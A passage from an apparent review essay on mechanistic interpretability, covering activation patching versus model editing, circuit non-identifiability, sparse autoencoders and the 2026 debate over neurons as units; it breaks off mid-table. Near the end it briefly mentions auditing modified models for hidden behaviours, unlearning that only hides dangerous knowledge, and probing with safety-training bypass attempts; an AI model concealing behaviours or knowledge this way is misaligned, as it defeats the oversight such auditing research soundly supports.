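One reason may be that ROME worked at almost every layer, which left little variation for the patching results to explain. Its average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and the patching results never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

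Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. Makelov and colleagues give a more specific explanation. They showed that a ROME edit in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL has almost the same effect as an intervention along a single direction, and that the effect nearly disappears without the disconnected part of that direction. So an edit can create a new route to the false answer in a layer that played no part in producing the true one.

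Patching measures where a representation carries information during a run, while editing shows where someone can override that information, so these results do not show that patching locates facts wrongly. But many researchers have treated successful edits as confirmation that they had found where a model stores something, and a successful edit is poor evidence of that.

### Checks that close the gap

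To find out whether a patch follows a route that the model already uses, researchers can patch the parts of a direction separately and compare the results with those from patching the whole component. In the three-activation network, this exposes the false route. They can also make a random change of the same size to see whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend using replacement values that occur in other runs, because a model may respond strangely to activations it never normally produces. They also suggest measuring effects on unrelated behaviour.

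A sparse autoencoder reproduces activations imperfectly, so replacing an activation with its reconstruction changes the model even before researchers edit any features. They can avoid this by keeping the original activation and adding only the change that the edit makes to the reconstruction. An edit that changes no features should then leave the output exactly as it was.

A direction found by training also has to work on examples that were not used to find it. Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts in one experiment, which Wu and colleagues criticise because such a direction may only force one particular answer. Miller and colleagues recommend that studies of circuits report the worst cases as well as the average.

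The most direct check is to trace which components write a signal and which ones read it. Makelov and colleagues did this for a direction they found in the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Patching along it removed 140.7% of the right name's lead, so the model usually switched to the wrong name. The effect was still 127.5% after they removed the part of the direction that the name movers cannot read. The S-inhibition heads write to this direction, and it is close to the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names (similarity 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions). For sentences of this kind, the patch therefore changes a signal that the model sends from one group of heads to another.

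## Whether a network has one correct interpretation

Even after researchers have traced a signal from the heads that write it to the heads that read it, another account of the network may fit the same evidence. Identifiability would rule this out. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if enough data would determine one value for each parameter. Suppose a model defines the output as a × b × x, and the observed output is always six times x. Then a and b could be 2 and 3, or 1 and 6, and more measurements of x and the output wouldn't show which pair is correct. A researcher would have to measure the intermediate value a × x or add an assumption.

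*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to interpretations of neural networks. Researchers who look for a circuit and then work out what its parts compute may find several circuits for one behaviour, or several readings of one circuit. Those who begin with an algorithm and look for activations that behave like its variables may find that several algorithms fit the network, or that one algorithm fits in several places.

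### Two circuits for XOR

XOR is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The following network computes it with four neurons, each of which turns a negative total into zero:

A = x + y, B = x + y − 1, C = x − y, D = y − x

The output is A − 2B + C + D, and it counts as on if it is above 0.5.

| x | y | A | B | C | D | A − 2B | C + D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
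| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B form a circuit that gives the right answer on its own by computing "at least one input, but not both". C and D form another that does so by computing "x without y, or y without x". A researcher who found only one of these circuits would have a sensible algorithm that makes no mistakes. But both circuits run on every input, so a complete description includes both rather than choosing between them. The researcher could detect the second circuit from the size of the output, which reaches 2 where either circuit alone would produce 1.

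Labels can create a different kind of ambiguity. Neuron A can be 0, 1 or 2, so a researcher who only allows "on" and "off" has to choose a threshold. A threshold below 1 makes A an OR neuron, and one above 1 makes it an AND neuron. Suppose another network had two copies of A, and later neurons used only their sum. The researcher could then label either copy OR and the other AND, and both labellings would fit all four input combinations. These would be two interpretations of one circuit if the researcher started from the circuit, or two locations for one algorithm if they started from the algorithm. The researcher could avoid the choice by saying that both neurons count how many inputs are on.

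### Counting every candidate

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate interpretations. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible circuit in it separately and found 85 that made no mistakes. For each of these circuits, they then listed the ways to label its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

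They also tried the reverse, starting with two formulas for XOR. For each formula, they searched for neurons where swapping activations always had the effect the formula predicted. They found 159 such matches, including some for each formula.

Larger networks had more interpretations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but the reduction stopped at about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

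These totals overstate the problem. If five connections in a network make no difference to the answer, each can be in or out of a circuit, which turns one perfect circuit into 32. On-off labels add more variants. But Méloux and colleagues also found interpretations that describe different algorithms, and they doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would help. It would be odd to reject a completely different explanation because it needs one more neuron. They see more promise in requiring an interpretation to account for the parts it leaves out. Under that rule, each circuit in the four-neuron network would be incomplete, and only the description that includes both would remain.

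### Circuits that share almost nothing

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for several and compare them. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this for GPT-2 on the task of choosing the right name in a sentence over a repeated one. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. With everything else set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the repeated name in every test sentence. When they ran 20 searches, only 11 connections were in all 20 circuits.

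Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active at the same time in normal use, unlike the backup heads, which take over after damage. There is room for doubt, because removing the first circuit from the model cut accuracy to 46%, about the same as guessing, even though 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections are essential or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit. In both cases, a circuit that works alone may not be an independent mechanism inside the model.

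The researchers even found a circuit of three connections that ranked the names correctly 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first feed-forward stage and one attention head to the output. Wang and colleagues had classed that head as a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of names it attends to. In this circuit, the head's queries and keys are cut off from the input, so it should attend equally to every token and lower the repeated name's score twice as much as the other name's. The circuit probably succeeds by counting names in this way. If so, it works only because the researchers switched off the signals that normally direct the head's attention.

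### Different circuits, same computation

Circuits can also look different while computing the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so the correct answer after "A B C D … A B C" was "D". The researchers varied only how common the words were in the models' training text. In each model, they ran three searches for each of four frequency bands and a mixed set, which gave 75 circuits in total.

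In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 36.6% of their combined connections. Two searches within the same band gave circuits with an overlap of only 38.5%. Most of the variation therefore came from the search itself, so the low overlap between bands is weak evidence of separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested what effect the differences had. They added the connections found for only one band to the connections shared by all bands. Accuracy on the other bands improved 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on that band. They also swapped activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the answer followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time, as often as for swaps within a band.

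Tests like these could miss real differences, so the team also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token. In six of them, where ablation had confirmed that the rules used different parts of the network, connections found for one rule did not help with the other. In the largest language model, circuits found with common words scored only 71.7% on rarer words, compared with 92.1% in the other direction. The team attributes this to the circuits for rarer words being larger.

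### Different settings, different conclusions

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a less reassuring result for GPT-2 small on the task of choosing a name. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale wanted to know whether two auditors who used the same tool with different but defensible settings would file compatible accounts.

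The settings came from published work and included the search method, the type of ablation and the measure of performance. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether early, middle or late layers contributed most. The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs of circuits. In the most common statement, early layers contributed most, and in the next most common, late layers did. Even among circuits of equal size, and with size left out of the statement, 27.1% of pairs differed on the layers. Random circuits differed more often, so the search results were not purely random.

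Mahale also checked whether the circuits were interchangeable, as those in the Pythia models seemed to be. Two circuits were typically both right or both wrong on about 60% of sentences. Given how accurate the circuits were, they would agree nearly that often by chance. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.015.

Part of the conflict between the two studies comes from the quality of the circuits. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections out of 32,491, and the smallest circuits were around 51% accurate. Circuits with near-chance accuracy wouldn't be expected to get the same sentences right. Mahale's largest circuits were 95% accurate and agreed on 92% of sentences, which is within the 78% to 93% range that Bayat Makou and colleagues report.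 That agreement was still barely above what chance would produce at that accuracy, but the circuits made too few mistakes for much of a comparison.

The studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method and changed the words. Mahale changed the type of ablation, which can change what a circuit explains, as it did for the choice between names. The tasks may matter too, because copying a sequence relies on a well-known pair of head types, while GPT-2 small has backup and negative heads for choosing names. Running swapping tests on accurate circuits from Mahale's range of settings would help separate these explanations. Until then, a claim that early layers contribute most means little without the settings that produced it.

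### Why separate groups of neurons can change an answer

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, researchers asked the model Qwen3-32B who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. It answered "Scar", but after they removed 18 neurons it answered "Simba", the main character's name. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied how many neurons such a change needs, using three smaller models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

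Yavuz tested three models on 10 or 11 two-step questions each. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the activations they have when the model is asked only for the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while changing 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each set of 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, changing four neurons was enough to switch the answer in the Qwen model, compared with seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

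Simple addition can produce the same result without two rival mechanisms in the model. Suppose each of the 12 neurons can reduce the right answer's lead by 0.5. If the lead is 1.8, any four neurons are enough to erase it, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If the lead is 4.8, it takes ten neurons, and any two sets of ten must overlap. The effects Yavuz measured were roughly additive. Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident, existing in 13 of 15 cases with a small lead and 4 of 13 with a large one, although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data.

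We can therefore claim that these neurons can change the answer, but not that they are the neurons that produce it. The redundancy is a fact about the network, so anyone who repeats the experiment with the same neurons and inputs should find it.

### When two descriptions count as one

Some interpretations differ only in form. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same motions. For such cases, Sun and Toneva propose in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

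The researchers can't examine every such network, so they instead use a test that compares two networks without first interpreting either. They create variants of each network by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation the same. Then they check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other network. The score is 0 if the variant is always the closer match, and 1 if it is closer only half the time.

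One test of this method used networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks came from six hand-written algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 implementations of each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, but pairs that combined a sorting algorithm with a counting one averaged only 0.01. On a task that involves choosing a name, GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13 across the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

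The score could help researchers avoid counting one algorithm twice. For language models, though, it depends on knowing which parts lie outside the circuit, and different searches can identify different parts. Researchers also can't tell from a high score what the shared algorithm is.

### A dispute over reorderings

Other interpretations do conflict, such as two accounts of small networks trained to combine reorderings of five objects. Each network receives two of the 120 possible reorderings and has to output the single reordering that has the same effect as applying one after the other.

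*A Toy Model of Universality* explained these networks with matrices, which are tables of numbers that can represent reorderings. In this explanation, the network looks up a matrix for each input, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for every possible answer. Two kinds of matrix accounted for 84.8% of the variation in one network's scores, and removing the rest did not increase its error.

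Stander and colleagues instead proposed that the network works by elimination. On their account, each neuron corresponds to a set of reorderings, such as the 24 that move the third object to the fifth position. If the right answer is in the set, the neuron stays close to zero. Otherwise it raises the scores of answers outside the set. Together, the neurons give one answer the highest score.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) examined both accounts and found that each described a real property of single neurons, but that neither explained how the neurons work together. The matrix account did not show how the neurons carry out the multiplication. The elimination account allowed many different weights, including some that would make the network fail. Wu and colleagues found a more specific pattern that implies both properties.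 In the most common case, the weights come from five evenly spaced points, with a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points.

This also explains why networks learn one kind of matrix much more often than another kind of the same size. The common kind needs 25 neurons, and the rare kind needs at least 100.

To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned them into programs that calculate an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach, without running every input. A program can give a high guarantee only if its account closely matches the weights. The elimination account guaranteed no accuracy above 0% for any of 100 trained networks. The new account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to run every input. The new account guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, many of which departed from the pattern in ways the team could identify.

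A guarantee of 0% does not refute an account, because the program may be too conservative. The interventions that Stander and colleagues used to test the elimination account were not decisive either, because Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that account could not be true and got results in the same direction. In this dispute, the weights were more informative than the interventions.

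### Which choices belong to the researcher

A behaviour can have several circuits without any of them being subjective. The network itself determines whether two routes are active when it is unmodified, and whether an algorithm's variables appear in more than one place. A researcher who calls one of several circuits "the circuit" makes a mistake that further searches can expose. Two equally accurate networks can have different circuits, but each network can still have one correct description.

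Evidence can also decide between rival algorithms, as long as some input, intervention or analysis of the weights could distinguish them. Checking how the neurons fit together showed that evidence could bear on the dispute over reorderings, which had looked like a matter of taste. For a large language model, the decisive evidence may be out of reach. The question would then stay open, but the answer still wouldn't depend on who interprets the network.

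An interpretation is subjective where nothing in the network could decide between two accounts and the researcher has to choose. For example, a researcher might choose to call a neuron OR or AND when it really counts to two, or choose how much detail an algorithm includes. Sparse autoencoders raise a similar worry, because two training runs on the same model can produce different features. Mahale's auditors could remove much of the subjectivity by stating their settings. Anyone can check the claim that early layers contribute most under a particular ablation and measure, but without those settings the claim partly reflects the auditor's choices.

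## Which parts of a network carry meaning

Before interpreting a network, a researcher has to divide it into parts. Someone could add the activation of a neuron in layer 3 to that of a neuron in layer 20 and correctly report that the total is high on texts about shipwrecks and tax law. But if no later component uses the total, this finding explains almost nothing about how the network works. More sensible choices of parts can have the same problem. Researchers have tried single neurons, directions in activation space and pieces of the weights, and in late 2026 they were again debating the use of neurons.

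### Three features in two neurons

Neurons would be the most convenient units to interpret if each responded to only one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes a hypothetical image classifier whose neurons fire only for specific features, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but notes that such neurons seem rare in large language models. OpenAI's results a year later supported this. GPT-4 wrote short explanations for 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that these explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

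Superposition could explain why. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three features: French text, recipes and computer code. A plane has room for two perpendicular directions but not for three, so the network might space them evenly, 120 degrees apart:

French = (1, 0), recipes = (−0.5, 0.87), code = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each pair lists the activations of neuron 1 and neuron 2, in that order. When several features are present, their pairs add up. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's pair, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero.

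| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | French reading | Recipe reading | Code reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Recipes | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Code | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French and recipes | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that occurs alone is recovered perfectly. When French and recipes occur together, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three features occur, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore suits features that rarely occur together. If each of the three occurs independently on 1% of tokens, two or more occur together on only about 3 tokens in 10,000. Larger layers also have room for many more features, because a thousand-dimensional space contains far more than a thousand nearly perpendicular directions.

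Both neurons in the table are polysemantic. Neuron 2 is positive for recipes and negative for code, and neuron 1 responds to all three features. But a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. If there were only two features, French at (1, 1) and recipes at (1, −1), each neuron would still respond to both. These two directions are perpendicular, so a later layer could read either feature exactly, whether or not the other was present.

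### What a sparse autoencoder minimises

A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions by learning to rewrite activations. Its encoder turns a list of activations, h, into a longer list of feature strengths, z, most of which should be zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild h from z. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a common form of the quantity that training makes as small as possible, on average over many activations:

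‖h − (b + Dz)‖² + λΩ(z)

D is the dictionary, a table with one direction for each feature, and b is a constant list. The rebuilt version of h is b + Dz, and the first term adds up the squared errors of its entries. The second term penalizes the use of many features. Ω(z) is often the sum of the strengths, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the errors.

Without the penalty, training would not favor the three directions in the example, because the autoencoder could rebuild every activation from the two neurons. Rebuilding a recipe's activation that way takes strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, ignoring signs, so the penalty would be 1.37λ. A dictionary entry that points in the recipe direction rebuilds the same activation with a strength of 1, for a penalty of λ.

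The penalty can also make the autoencoder learn features that the network doesn't have. A French recipe produces the activations (0.5, 0.87). The autoencoder can rebuild them with the French entry and the recipe entry, each with a strength of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the dictionary has room for a separate "French recipe" entry, the penalty falls to λ, so training may add one even if every later layer uses the French and recipe information separately. The general French feature may then stay inactive on French recipes. Researchers call this absorption, and Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that because of it, an inactive feature is poor evidence that the information is absent.

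The penalty also makes the strengths come out too low. For a single feature with a true strength of 1, the total is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest when z is 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the strength comes out as 0.9. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of features for each input, but someone has to choose that number, and nobody knows the right one for a language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test on artificial data made from 128 known features. Autoencoders of this kind recovered 98.4% of the features when they kept 20 per input, and 23.4% when they kept 50.

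### Similar scores from random networks

Early results favoured the autoencoders. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used one to break down the activity of a 512-neuron layer in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including some that responded to DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. An evaluator who did not know which units were features and which were neurons rated the features as much more interpretable.

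Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. In several settings, the features had average interpretability scores similar to those from trained transformers. The text itself may be part of the reason. Even a random transformer gives the word "Paris" the same initial embedding every time, so an autoencoder can find a "Paris" feature in it. Text may also contain many overlapping features that a random network preserves, or the network may add more overlap. Some features from the trained models clearly came from learning, but researchers could not tell from the average scores which autoencoders had found them.

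Training the same autoencoder twice can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. Only about 30% of the features appeared in both runs. Some of the others may still be real, because the model could have more features than one autoencoder can hold, but neither set is a definitive list of the features the model uses. Finding a feature in both runs doesn't show that the model uses it either, since two runs on a random network could both find "Paris".

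Korznikov and colleagues got the near-equal scores described earlier by randomising the autoencoder instead of the language model. These three results don't settle whether a particular feature is real, but they show that a high average score is not enough to establish it. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes and even causal analyses can also produce plausible explanations of random networks, so researchers who switch to another unit still need to compare their results with a randomised baseline.

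### Dividing the weights

Sparse autoencoders are also limited because they learn from activations without information about how later layers use them. Parameter decomposition instead divides the weights, which do the computing. In 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a method that tries to split the weights into simple pieces that add up to the original weights, with the network needing as few pieces as possible for any one input.

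Suppose a layer receives two numbers, x and y, and its outputs are 2x + y and x + 2y. It is possible to split its weights into two pieces:

- The first piece adds 1.5(x + y) to both outputs.
- The second piece adds 0.5(x − y) to the first output and subtracts it from the second.

The two pieces together give exactly the original outputs. If x and y are always equal, the second piece contributes nothing and can be removed. The same is true of the first piece if y is always −x. On a mixture of these two kinds of input, the layer has two mechanisms and uses one at a time.

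The result depends on the inputs. If x and y are never on together, a better split puts everything that depends on x in one piece and everything that depends on y in the other, because each input then needs only one piece instead of the two it would need with the first split. So even a method that works on the weights can give different units for different data.

This approach has a clear advantage over sparse autoencoders because the pieces add up to the real weights and leave no unexplained remainder. It also allows a mechanism to extend over several neurons. However, Braun and colleagues showed that their method can find the right pieces only in toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. Researchers can't check the results the same way in a large language model, because they don't know what the right pieces are.

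### Cammarata's case for neurons

One advantage of neurons over directions that researchers find afterwards is that each neuron is a unit of the network's own computation, because a feed-forward layer applies its simple function to each neuron separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons can describe a model's activity with as few active units as sparse autoencoders can. They also used neurons to trace circuits that affect the model's behaviour.

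Cammarata went much further in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026. Cammarata helped to write the 2020 paper on InceptionV1 that made polysemantic neurons famous, and now argues that its authors misread their evidence. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article, gives the example of the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that both share. This can be tested, because the neuron should then respond to a V shape on something else, such as the neckline of a jumper.

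The essay's best evidence against superposition comes from retraining InceptionV1. Cammarata's team had originally found almost no interpretable neurons in the network's last layer. In a version with the same size and training data but architectural improvements that have since become standard, Cammarata rates 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons as easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smallest had neurons with broader meanings, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. If lack of room forced networks to mix unrelated features, the smallest versions should have had the strangest neurons instead.

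On this account, much of the remaining polysemanticity arises when a neuron's meaning expands step by step. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A person who saw only the first and last stages would probably call them unrelated.

For language models, the essay gives a preliminary estimate from Qwen3-32B, counting "poles", the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity. It estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Counting poles rather than whole neurons makes the result look more favorable. For example, Neuron 2 in the table of three features is polysemantic and its layer is in superposition, but it would count as two poles with one job each, one for recipes and one for code.

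The figure also depends on which activations count. One neuron in the essay responds strongly to the *Titanic*, but also responds weakly to things such as other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata says the share of neurons with one job changes with the cutoff for weak activations and with what counts as one thing, and asks readers to treat the number as a rough guide. Comparing it with OpenAI's 1.7% would be misleading, because OpenAI's explanations had to account for most of the variation in a neuron's activity, which is a different test from having one main job. The models and tools have also improved, and we can't tell from the two numbers how much each change contributed.

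Cammarata works at Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability products and therefore gains if people believe that large models can be interpreted. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's financial interest does not make the results wrong, but it makes replication by other groups more valuable.

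### Which neurons matter, and what they do

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Goodfire published in November, gives more detailed evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The team looked for three results that would have counted against neurons as units: that weak activity spread over many neurons accounts for most of the computation, that each neuron has too many roles to list, or that short descriptions fail to predict what neurons do.

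To test the first possibility, they removed the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations each time the model ran. The model's loss rose by 2.9%, so most of the useful activity is in a small minority of strong activations, at least on average. But an average can hide rare failures. If the normal loss were 2, a 2.9% rise could mean that every correct token became about 6% less likely, or that one token in 100 became about 330 times less likely and the rest did not change.

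For the second test, the team traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output. They then grouped the occasions when the neuron fires into modes, each with its own role in the computation. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron, for example, had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. This is better evidence than a list of similar-looking texts, because it includes what the network does with the neuron's output. Two kinds of text that look unrelated can belong to one mode if the network uses the neuron's output in the same way for both. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

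For the third, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to predict the neuron's activity. The predictions distinguished text that makes a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since the description "Colorado" would pass even if the neuron responded to every western state. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with predictions from its description recovered 73% of the performance that could be restored after removing the neuron. The descriptions work best for the strongest activations, which the network also depends on most.

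### One neuron, one output

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that people usually judge a neuron by the texts that make it fire. They looked instead at the fixed list of numbers that a neuron adds to the residual stream, and used a tool called the J-lens to translate those numbers into words.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron fires on two seemingly unrelated questions and makes "John" more likely in both cases. One question is about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, and the other is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention this connection. Someone who studied only the neuron's inputs would call it polysemantic, but its effect on the output suggests a single function.

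Shone and Dunlap used this approach to answer three common objections to neurons.

| Objection | What they found |
|---|---|
| A neuron fires on several unrelated inputs | In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once |
| The way a model represents a concept changes between layers | When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them |
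| Facts are spread over many neurons | Making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact |

The 1% figure does not confirm Cammarata's 90%, because the two measure different things. A neuron that writes "John" in a hundred unrelated situations would score well on Shone and Dunlap's measure, but someone asking why it fired on a given text would still have to work out which of the hundred situations applied. A full description of a neuron must include both the conditions under which it fires and its output.

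The answer to the third objection is also partial. If a fact depends on fifty neurons, reading each one helps a researcher see what the model uses, but the researcher still needs to know how much each neuron contributes and whether the others would compensate for its loss.

A second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons selected without labelled examples detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. This matches DeepMind's results with sparse autoencoders. Neurons were about as good as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models, and provided evidence that most of the "unlearning" methods tested hide dangerous knowledge without removing it.

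### What the critics dispute

Reactions to Cammarata's essay ranged from calling it the most important AI paper of the year to dismissing it. *Media Monitor* reports that Potts, who had defended interpretability against sceptics a year earlier, considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda found it interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture significantly. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far. These comments date from October. The two November studies provide some of the evidence the essay was criticised for lacking, but they do not resolve the hard problems.

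Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research group that studies how to explain neural networks mathematically, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right. Cammarata counts neurons whose main function a person can name, while Hilton's figure covers the workings of the whole model, including how the neurons combine. A person could name the main function of 90% of the neurons and still understand very little about how they work together.

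In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the group inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion weights, must keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's test. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The number needed for each token rose in all four families of ordinary models (those without experts).

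| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Reading 286,000 neuron descriptions at one per second would take more than three days and cover only one token. Software could read them, but a person would still need a summary, which would itself need testing. The result is consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main job, but it shows that even when individual neurons are readable, there can be too many for a person to read. Part of the increase may come from the measure, because larger models usually have a lower loss, so a limit of 2.9% of that loss is stricter.

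The group also criticises how Goodfire counted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that runs on every token, and Goodfire left it untouched when removing weak activations. With the shared expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, compared with 7.8% in the chosen experts alone. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed from about 18% to 12%. Activity is still concentrated in a minority of neurons, but less so than the headline figure suggests.

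Mixture-of-experts models can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends an expert only Python code, every neuron in that expert will seem to specialise in Python. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, so the effect may be smaller there. The group also plans a separate study to test Cammarata's 90% estimate.

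The text used to study a model may matter as much as the choice of model. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that people want interpretability mainly for unexpected behaviour, so an explanation should work on unfamiliar inputs and give a researcher information that the prompt doesn't. The post suggests trying gibberish, system prompts, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and attempts to get around a model's safety training. A neuron could seem to have one clear meaning on ordinary web pages but behave differently on these inputs.

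The post reports no case in which Goodfire's descriptions failed on such texts, so this is a gap in the evidence, not a refutation. Goodfire did go beyond existing text by having its agents use the descriptions to write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something the neurons respond to, but it cannot show that nothing else makes them fire, which is what a safety auditor would most want to know.

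### From readable neurons to a whole computation

A tested description of a neuron supports a limited causal claim that the neuron becomes active under stated conditions and that its activity makes certain outputs more likely. This is enough to suggest where to intervene, and sometimes to explain a specific mistake, but it does not establish what the network computes when it combines that neuron with others.

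The XOR network discussed earlier shows why. Its neuron A counts the inputs that are on, and its neuron B is 1 only if both are. These descriptions are complete and correct for every possible input. Yet the network's answer depends on how the next layer combines them:

| x | y | A | B | A − 2B | A − B | B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
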